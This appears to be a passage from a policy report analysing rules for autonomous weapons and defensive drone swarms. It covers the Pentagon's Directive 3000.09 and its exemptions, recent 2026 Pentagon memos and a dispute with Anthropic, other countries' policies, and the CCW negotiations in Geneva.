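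Early experiments do not need this approval. Formal development usually starts only after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, not for tests and exercises. AFRICOM's field demonstration and the one at Shaw Air Force Base therefore probably fell outside the process, regardless of what the drones could do. But if AFRICOM left a prototype behind to guard a real base, that would count as fielding.

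Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- **1.2.d(1):** semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- **1.2.d(2):** operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They may protect installations with personnel, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles.
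- **1.2.d(3):** operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- **1.2.d(4):** autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets.

An exempt weapon still goes through the Pentagon's normal approval process, and officials should record why it is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify it for anything outside the exemption without senior approval. Commanders at an air base therefore can't decide on their own to send exempt drone interceptors after a truck, even if the software change takes only a few minutes.

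### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 rewrite changed little in the directive as a whole, as most commentators noted. Lawfare described its purpose as clarity rather than substantial change, and ASDNews reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) that the core was the same. But several of the smaller changes matter a good deal for protective swarms.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
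|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt supervised weapons | Any target except humans | Materiel targets |
| Defence of a base | "Static defense of manned installations" | Also networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Defence of crewed platforms | Onboard weapons only | Onboard or networked weapons |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if they are operationally deployed |
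| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time and area |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its link | Must not select new targets by itself | No specific rule |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception |

The change to networked defence helps swarms most. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 wording, interceptors on a hill 5 kilometres from an air base might not have counted as its static defence. They now can if they are part of a network that defends the base. The directive does not define "local defense" or set a maximum distance.

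The same wording could cover swarms released from cargo aircraft, as described in the Air Force's September 2026 request. Drones guarding a base with people on it do not have to be based there. Drones protecting the transport plane in flight are a networked defence of a platform with people on board. In both cases the exemption applies only if an operator supervises the drones and their targets are materiel.

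The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may be the broadest. Unlike the one for bases, it does not require local defence or a time-critical or saturation attack. A patrol drone over a fence is arguably an operationally deployed autonomous vehicle, so on a literal reading, armed drones guarding it would be exempt from senior review wherever it went, including over enemy territory. The drafters may have intended something narrower, such as protecting an expensive uncrewed ship. In 2012 the exemption for supervised weapons covered only the defence of places and vehicles with people in them, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023.

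The loss of the 2012 rule about broken links is probably less serious than it looks. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it isn't semi-autonomous under the 2023 exemption. The directive also requires every weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its intended limits to stop or ask an operator. Still, the 2012 rule specified exactly what a drone had to do when it lost contact, which is more useful to engineers than having to infer it from a definition.

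The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver, and the 2023 text dropped that exclusion. However, the 2023 waiver covers only the senior review, and another paragraph requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The better reading is that the legal review is still required, though perhaps senior officials no longer have to wait for its result.

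The 2023 text is stricter on some points. It limits engagements by area as well as time, and it makes clear that a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review unless an exemption applies. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This partly addresses the concern about software updates, but the weapon's owner still has to recognise when a change is big enough to require a new review.

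### The four cases at the air base

| Case | Paragraph | Senior review | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol | 1.1.b(2) | No; the directive does not apply | The drones carry no weapon |
| Jamming of drones | 1.2.d(4) | No | The force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and the target is materiel |
| Interception of drones | 1.2.d(2) | No | An operator supervises, and the drones are attacking a base with people on it |
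| Force against people or crewed vehicles, autonomous | 1.2.c | Yes, twice; crewed vehicles are arguable | Software selects the targets |
| Force against people or crewed vehicles, semi-autonomous | 1.2.d(1) | No | An operator selects each target or specific group, and there is no autonomous mode |

**Unarmed patrol.** None of the directive's rules on testing, training or human judgment apply to the camera swarm. That makes sense for a patrol that only alerts a guard, but less sense when the same images guide a gun or a missile, as they did in Gaza in 2021. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system. The patrol would then come under the directive as soon as its data fed into an attack. This definition would need a limit, because nearly every military sensor feeds into an attack sooner or later.

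The directive also excludes mines. If the Pentagon classified an explosive drone that waits on the ground as a mine, the drone would not need senior review under the directive, but the separate rules on mines would apply.

**Jamming of drones.** The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of exempt non-lethal force. The 2023 text drops the example but keeps the category. Unlike the exemption for interceptors, this one does not require an operator to supervise, so a jamming swarm could run all night unwatched. That seems too permissive near a public road, where a jammed drone carrying explosives could fall on a car.

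**Interception of drones.** The exemption covers defending an air base against thirty converging attack drones, because the targets are objects, they come in a saturation attack, and the base has people on it. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, so it would still apply if the software mistook a medical helicopter for a drone. The directive would treat an attack on the helicopter as an "unintended engagement", which testing and design should make unlikely.

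Other situations fit less well. A single quadcopter hovering over the runway and filming is a nuisance and may be gathering intelligence, but it is hard to call that a time-critical attack. An unstaffed fuel depot does not count as an installation with personnel. In either situation, the base could have an operator select the target, but the interceptor would then qualify as semi-autonomous only if it had no autonomous mode. An interceptor with both modes would need a senior review to cover the extra use.

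A harder question is whether the operator can supervise the swarm in practice. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the earlier example, an operator had 26 seconds to check ten interceptions before the first collisions. If the worst likely mistake is the loss of a friendly quadcopter, 26 seconds may be enough to meet the definition. If airliners use the same airspace, it probably isn't, and the swarm should lose its exemption. The directive sets no minimum time and no number of targets per operator, so the officials who write down the exemption must decide whether the supervision is adequate.

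**Force against people or crewed vehicles.** An autonomous swarm that fires on people at the fence is not banned, but it needs senior approval twice, whether or not an operator supervises it. The rule is less clear for the truck that brings them. The exemption covers only "materiel", which the directive leaves a separate Pentagon dictionary to define. A truck is equipment, and ramming the gate of a staffed base might count as a time-critical attack. A commander could therefore argue that a supervised swarm may attack the truck without senior review, even though the driver would die. The 2012 text had the same gap, since it ruled out selecting humans as targets but did not mention vehicles with humans inside. The Pentagon could close the gap by limiting the exemption to "uncrewed" materiel.

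If an operator selects the targets, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though it kills people. The operator doesn't have to select them one by one, because twelve raiders at the gate would seem to count as a "specific target group". The swarm could then choose the order and timing of its shots. If the software mistook a mechanic running across the yard for a thirteenth raider, the mechanic would be a target nobody had selected, but the weapon would still not have needed senior review. The number of approvals depends on who picks the group, although the danger to bystanders depends more on how well the software keeps track of who is in it.

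The intended use of a drone also affects which process applies. If the Pentagon intends to use a drone like Anduril's Altius only with an operator deciding on each engagement, it can classify the drone as semi-autonomous. Dropping that restriction would change the drone's category and trigger a review.

### Criticism and the Pentagon's reply

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new directive had similar shortcomings to the old one. Both list ways autonomous weapons can fail, such as coding errors, lost communications and enemy jamming, yet both allow armed forces to build them. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty with binding limits. An internal policy cannot replace one, because the department that wrote the policy can also waive or rewrite it, as NSPM-11 illustrates.

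The wording also became more cautious about what testing can achieve. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected in realistic conditions, while the 2023 version required measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that they would. The newer phrase is more accurate, since no test can guarantee how a swarm will behave against an enemy who is trying to confuse it, but it does not specify how much confidence is enough.

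The Pentagon responds to complaints about the exemptions by saying that they remove only one layer of oversight. It requires "extensive testing, reviews and management oversight" for any weapon, ASDNews reported. The directive supports this, since exempt interceptors still need a legal review, trained operators, protection against hacking and realistic tests, including an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". This analysis is particularly important for swarms. Later software changes also need testing. The exemption for base defence is therefore justifiable on paper, especially when an attack leaves only seconds to respond.

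In practice, this depends on people following the rules, and the recent evidence is not encouraging. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, writes that the congressional watchdog GAO reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons for target recognition, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. That office sets the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, so the cut would weaken the safeguard that the reply relies on.

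Outsiders can't easily judge the senior review. Before the 2023 rewrite, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps the services kept their designs within the exemptions to avoid it. Since then the Pentagon has become less open. In January 2023 it told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of reviewed weapons would help an enemy, but the Pentagon could publish the number of reviews and refusals without describing any weapon.

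AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress enacted a provision covering legal reviews and the notification of waivers. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft defence bill for 2027. According to Liang, the draft would write the review process into law and explain what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and end its attack, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect data on failures and near misses.

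For the air base, the requirement to supervise would matter most. An unsupervised jamming swarm, which the directive exempts from senior review, might no longer be acceptable. A log of near misses would also be valuable, because there is otherwise little record of wrongful interceptions that an operator stops in time. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate text's chances uncertain.

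### The counter-drone memo and the new command

While Congress discussed more safeguards, the Pentagon was trying to speed up counter-drone defences. In October 2026 a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a memo dated 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. He also promises that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

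The memo keeps legal reviews. The November version sends completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser; an earlier version named a deputy general counsel instead. The November version also drops a line saying this deputy would help coordinate a review before fielding. The reason for the correction is not public, and the correction may be only a change of office.

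The effect on incentives may be larger, because an official who delays an interceptor swarm when medical helicopters are flying nearby now has to report the delay as a risk. Such reporting is useful if paperwork caused the delay, and the large number of drones over American bases makes the impatience understandable. But the report would list sound safety objections in the same column as paperwork problems. Recording the expected danger to friendly and civil aircraft next to the risk of inaction would give senior officials a fairer picture.

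Hegseth also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets targets of a first working capability by 1 October 2027 and a nominee for commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the planners expect the defense secretary to delegate existing powers.

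The command is meant to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to equip and train forces. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for testing, training and legal review. A new command that developed its own swarms would need the same duties, and the overdue revision would be an obvious place to assign them. A single headquarters could make oversight easier by testing swarms consistently, but oversight could weaken if officers whose job is to spread drones quickly also decide when the drones are ready.

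### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also try to limit what armed forces do with their software. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including a designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one.

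NSPM-11 supports the Pentagon's position. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or restrict its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

The government is concerned that a supplier able to switch off the air base's interceptors during an attack would be a weak point in the defence, and that an enemy might exploit the same switch. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how a country defends itself. The argument for contractual limits is that the directive allows fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve, so "any lawful use" includes them, and a contract is one of the few checks that an outsider can impose. That check is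 fragile, because another supplier may offer the same software without the limits.

The dispute affects most protective swarms less than the headlines suggest. A refusal to support fully autonomous weapons would not obviously cover a camera patrol or an interceptor whose operator chooses each drone to intercept. It could cover a supervised interceptor swarm, depending on how the contract defines "fully autonomous". A ban on use against people would be easier for both sides to apply.

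### Other countries

No other country discussed here has published rules on autonomous weapons as detailed as the American directive. The other countries' armed forces may have stricter internal orders, but outsiders cannot check whether a swarm complies with orders they have not seen. The law of war is a common minimum, and the United Kingdom, China, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine must also review new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol.

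**United Kingdom.** The British defence ministry's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, while the American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". People can provide this involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. An interceptor swarm limited to a small area, a short time and drone targets could therefore be acceptable without an operator watching every collision. A swarm that fired on people at a fence would be much harder to justify. The British policy has no public list of exemptions like paragraph 1.2.d of the American directive, which makes it more flexible but less predictable.

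**China and Russia.** In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China says that people should keep control of weapons, but it has not published an approval process that shows what this would mean for a swarm. Russia has released an outline of how its armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI, in which it accepts that people must stay in control but insists that each state may decide how. Neither government explains in public whether a base commander could let interceptors choose their own targets, or who would have to approve it. Unpublished rules may exist, but a neighbouring state that sees a swarm near its border would have little information about the rules governing it.

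**Israel and South Korea** have some of the longest experience with automated border and base defences, and their practice is easier to observe than their policy. Israel's Trophy system fires at incoming rockets without human approval, while soldiers control the guns on the Gaza fence. This resembles the American distinction between materiel targets and people, but it is a pattern in particular weapons rather than a published limit. South Korea's general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI used only for national defence or security. The safeguards on a sentry gun or a swarm therefore depend on military orders and on what the buyer asks the manufacturer to build.

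**Ukraine.** The plans for civilian AI regulation in Ukraine's 2024 white paper exclude the defence sector. Ukraine is under daily attack and has strong reasons not to slow down its drone makers, and its units can learn within days whether new software works. The drawback is that the human role can vary between units, which may explain the conflicting accounts of who selects the targets for Swarmer's drones.

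**European Union.** Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The Act therefore does not cover an army's interceptor swarm or its camera patrol, and each member state sets its own rules for both.

The exclusion depends on how the drones are used, so a military camera swarm can come under the Act if the army lends it to the border police to look for migrants. AI that authorities use to detect or identify people in border control is generally "high-risk", a category with duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An unarmed border patrol, which the American directive does not cover, could therefore be subject to more detailed rules in Europe than an armed swarm at a military base. A government might try to avoid those rules by describing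 border patrols as national security, and courts would have to decide whether that description was accurate.

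## International rules proposed for autonomous weapons

National rules bind only the country that writes them, so neighbouring countries with drone swarms share no limits beyond the general law of war. Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

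### How the CCW works

The CCW, concluded in 1980, is a framework treaty to which countries attach protocols on particular weapons. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from war. A country that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the countries that accepted it, even if all 128 parties agreed on the text.

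The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects. This gives Russia, the United States and China a reason to take part, because nobody can outvote them, but it also lets any one government stop or weaken a text that most others want. In 2011 the parties failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions. Other states had already banned those weapons through a separate treaty in 2008, as they had banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. None of the three powers has joined either ban.

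The CCW's most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it widely. Agreeing on rules for autonomous weapons is harder because software that selects targets already helps to defend ships and bases, while armies lose little by giving up lasers designed to blind people.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from informal expert meetings in 2014 to a formal expert group, set up in 2016, and its guiding principles of 2019. The group met three times in 2021 but could not agree on conclusions. Its options ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. In 2023 the parties gave the group a new task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The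 words "without prejudging its nature" allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same draft.

### The definition in the September 2026 report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Paragraph 25 describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated the agreed reading for the record just before the adoption, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function affects whether it fits the description. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not adopt them.

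This reading is broader than the American one, under which a drone's classification can depend on its intended use. Paragraph 25 appears to cover a drone that can find and attack targets by itself, even if standing orders forbid using it that way.

The description excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack. If an operator marks twelve incoming drones and the swarm can add two more by itself because they look similar, the swarm is choosing within a class of targets, so the description covers it.

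Delegations also disagreed about when a person has to make the choice. According to another United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate argued that a human has already made the critical judgment once personnel have determined a specific target, and asked the group to delete a reference to "the moment of engagement". The request is reasonable for base defence, because an operator may select an attacker a minute before the interceptor reaches it. But in that time the software could lose the target and pick up another aircraft.

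### Prohibitions and human control

The report's prohibitions stay close to existing law. The July draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final version keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. Existing law already forbids armies to use such weapons, so the main gain is that all the parties have accepted this rule for autonomous weapons in particular. The text does not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

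The report also affirms that compliance with the law requires "control and human judgment". The July draft read "human judgement and control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government could have argued that control by software was enough.

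Even so, governments can read the requirement narrowly. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads one subparagraph as allowing autonomous functions, including for "self-protection", within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander who set a swarm's area, duration and target type before activating it could comply without watching each interception. Türkiye also reads "must" in the text as expressing only obligations that a state already has.

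The final version omits several provisions from earlier versions that would have mattered for swarms. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported wording. The report no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the law of war, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. It therefore no longer covers human rights law, which limits what an armed swarm may do to migrants or protesters in peacetime.

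The most serious cut for swarms is the wording on predictability and reliability, since their group behaviour is hard to foresee even when every drone works as designed. Some protection remains. When presenting the report, in den Bosch described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. A base commander could meet that requirement with a good forecast, but the deleted words would also have required engineers to show that the swarm behaved as forecast.

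The late changes disappointed many delegations. On 3 September, Switzerland called the draft under discussion "a minimum substantive basis" and warned against further deletions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria and Human Rights Watch still considered the result good enough to start negotiations. Governments accepted the same paragraphs but recorded different views of what they meant, hence the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?" of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

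### The ICRC's proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict the situations in which they are used, for example to those where no civilians are present, and require supervision that allows a person to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

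The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the July draft, proposes wording for two of these points. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording closely follows the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier versions of the group's text contained that restriction, but the July draft omits it.

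The ICRC gives three reasons for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police and border forces might also adopt them, though human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Finally, armed groups and criminals might obtain or modify them.

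Russia disagrees and told the September meeting that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm in war. Software does not panic or seek revenge, and a future system might recognise surrender better than a frightened guard at night. If engineers could demonstrate that, the ICRC's first reason would be much weaker. The other two would remain, because a weapon that works well for a disciplined army can still be stolen or used against a crowd. So far, there is little public evidence that any system can reliably recognise surrender in combat.

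The argument for restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as warships, is that other objects can quickly gain or lose their status as military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but has returned to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

The restriction makes defence harder, because attackers also use civilian vehicles. Suppose a pickup truck carrying a bomb breaks through the air base's fence and drives the 600 metres to the fuel store at 20 metres per second, arriving in 30 seconds. An operator who needs 15 seconds to approve a strike can still stop the truck if a weapon is within a few seconds' reach. Requiring a human decision is therefore practical against one truck, but much less so against several arriving together.

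### The Stop Killer Robots campaign

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants the expert group's text to become binding law. In a March 2026 statement, it asked the expert group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from one section, arguing that the measures listed there should become the basis for legal rules (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

*Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British member of the coalition, proposes rules structured much like the ICRC's. They would ban systems that target people, systems whose conditions for using force cannot be effectively understood by people, and systems that could change those conditions themselves. Users of all other systems would have to understand them, take responsibility for them and control when, where and for how long they operate.

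The ban on systems that change their own conditions for using force is especially relevant to swarms that learn. It would not cover an interceptor that gets better at steering towards a drone, but it would cover one that learns from a night of attacks to treat every low, fast aircraft as hostile, and so might attack a microlight the next morning. Engineers could comply by letting a swarm adapt its movements while locking its target profiles until a person approves a new version.

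### The four cases under both texts

| Case | ICRC proposal | Expert group's text |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol | Outside the rules | Outside, unless it forms one system with a weapon that fires without an operator |
| Jamming of drones | Probably outside if a lost radio link is the only effect | Unclear; the description depends partly on effects |
| Interception of drones | Allowed within limits if the drones are military by nature | Allowed with control and human judgment |
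| Force against people | Banned | Allowed if users can comply with the law of war |
| Force against crewed vehicles | Allowed against a tank within limits, banned against a pickup truck | Allowed if users can comply with the law of war |

Neither text exempts defensive systems. Paragraph 25 applies regardless of a weapon's purpose, and the ICRC's limits depend on the kind of target. A swarm protecting a base would face the same rules as one opening an invasion if both attacked the same kinds of targets in the same way. The Pentagon, by contrast, exempts some supervised weapons from senior review because they defend a base or a ship.

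In practice, the ICRC's proposal would favour many defensive weapons. A gun that shoots down missiles, for example, attacks objects that are military by nature, often far from civilians. But the proposal would also allow offensive weapons that meet the same conditions, such as the Harpy, which attacks radars. It would even allow an autonomous attack on a tank with soldiers inside, because the ban on targeting people covers only attacks in which the software selects people as targets.

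The unarmed camera swarm used for patrol falls outside both sets of rules as long as a guard decides what happens after an alert. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. If the swarm's detections automatically triggered a tower gun to aim and fire, the cameras and the gun would together fit that description, even if the drones and the gun were bought under separate contracts.

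**Jamming.** The chair noted that one part of paragraph 25 depends on a system's effects. How that part applies to jamming may therefore depend on what the jammed drone carries and where it falls, as with the existing rules on attacks. A treaty would need to settle whether the expected or the actual effect counts, since the two can differ for the same equipment.

An attack drone built for war is a military objective by nature, like a missile. Many drones over bases are commercial quadcopters. A quadcopter with a grenade strapped to it is arguably a weapon, but one that only films the runway is at most a military objective through its use. Under the ICRC's limit, a person would have to approve intercepting the one that only films. This would be a small burden on the base, since a single hovering quadcopter leaves more time to respond than a mass attack.

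The texts differ most on force against people or crewed vehicles. Under the ICRC's proposal, armed drones could not select the raiders at the fence by themselves, even during a battle. A guard could still choose a target and order a drone to attack it. Under the group's text, a commander could activate an autonomous swarm against people if its use met the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Those requirements may effectively ban such use beside a public road, but a commander who judged the area clear of civilians could argue that they permit it.

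### How the limits would bind a swarm

The CCW group's 2023 report already called for limits on types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. In den Bosch described one paragraph of the September 2026 draft as essentially in line with that report. These limits would affect a swarm differently from a single missile.

Suppose the commander of the air base activates interceptors for ten minutes, only inside the fence, only against uncrewed aircraft, and for no more than 30 engagements. The time limit leaves less time for mistakes. At the earlier rate of ten false alerts a day, the swarm would attack something harmless about once in every 14 activations. But an interceptor flying at 60 metres per second can cover 36 kilometres in ten minutes, so the time limit alone would not keep it near the base.

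A limit on the number of engagements is easy to apply to interceptors that destroy themselves by ramming their targets, because launching 30 drones permits at most 30 collisions. Armed or jamming drones can attack repeatedly, so they would have to keep a shared count. If an enemy cut their links, each drone could count only its own attacks. The designers could instead allow each of ten drones three attacks, which requires no communication, but drones on the quiet side of the base would have attacks left while those on the other side ran out.

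A limit on engagements also has to specify whether it applies to each drone or to the whole swarm. If every drone is a separate weapon, a limit of three engagements per weapon allows a swarm of 100 to attack 300 times. The December draft's phrase "one or more weapons" would let regulators treat the swarm as one system with one total. That would be better for people on the ground, because the number of aircraft sharing the attacks makes no difference to them.

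All of these limits would weaken the defence against a saturation attack. With a limit of 30 engagements against 100 attackers, at least 70 would get through unless the commander authorised more. A commander could plan to raise the limit during a confirmed mass attack, but a treaty that allowed unlimited renewals would restrain very little. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons kept away from civilians, which would be even harder at this base because guards would first have to close the public road, and in the earlier example they had only 75 seconds' warning.

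### Where governments stand

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties to the CCW, or 55% of its membership. Before the November conference, seven countries called for negotiations on a protocol in 2027, when the ICRC also wanted them to begin.

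The disagreement is partly about whether existing law is enough. Liu and Harjani (2026), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, attribute the division to geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries. Both help explain why states with advanced drone programmes have been among the most reluctant to accept a treaty. A government that expects a rival to cheat may sincerely refuse a treaty for security reasons, even when refusing also benefits the country's manufacturers.

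Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It supported a new mandate for the expert group as a forum for discussion and considers talks outside the CCW counterproductive.

**The United States** also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes sharp disagreements at the March session, where several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. Before the November decision, the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

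**China** says it supports developing rules within the CCW and called in September for a mandate that everyone could accept. Its 2022 working paper divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, work without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, an interceptor swarm with a working recall command would be acceptable, and so would most armed swarms that an army is likely to build.

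India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It argued that the CCW was the right forum, and it has called a binding treaty premature. Keeping the talks in the CCW lets India block a result it dislikes, because the CCW works by consensus.

**Ukraine** has the most direct experience of the problem. In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called for global rules on AI in weapons, comparing the urgency to that of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and warned of drones that would attack people and infrastructure with no human involved. Ukraine's forces already use swarm software, and Zelenskyy supported common limits without suggesting that Ukraine would give up its drones while Russia kept its own.

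Other governments fall between these positions. The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not call for a treaty. Türkiye said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Austria argued that it should, and predicted that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the open questions.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

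The parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished early on Saturday the 21st. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The United States was among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate one. Peru, whose ambassador was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, had proposed a two-year plan.

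The result was a compromise that gives experts two years to draft an instrument but leaves its legal form undecided. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, because governments have moved from collecting possible elements to drafting an instrument, but it could still be a political declaration, and any party could still block it.

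Large majorities count for little under this procedure. A few weeks earlier, in October 2025, 163 states had supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, compared with 156 the previous year. The resolution urged the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Such resolutions are not binding, but they show that supporters would have a large majority if they decided to leave the CCW.

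States could move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW and adopt a treaty by vote in the General Assembly, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three countries blocked consensus. The treaty would probably have stricter rules than the CCW would accept, but Russia and the United States would likely not join. It might still influence them by making some weapons harder to export or to use alongside allies, although several of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty once they felt threatened.

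US President Trump and Chinese President Xi also discussed AI directly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

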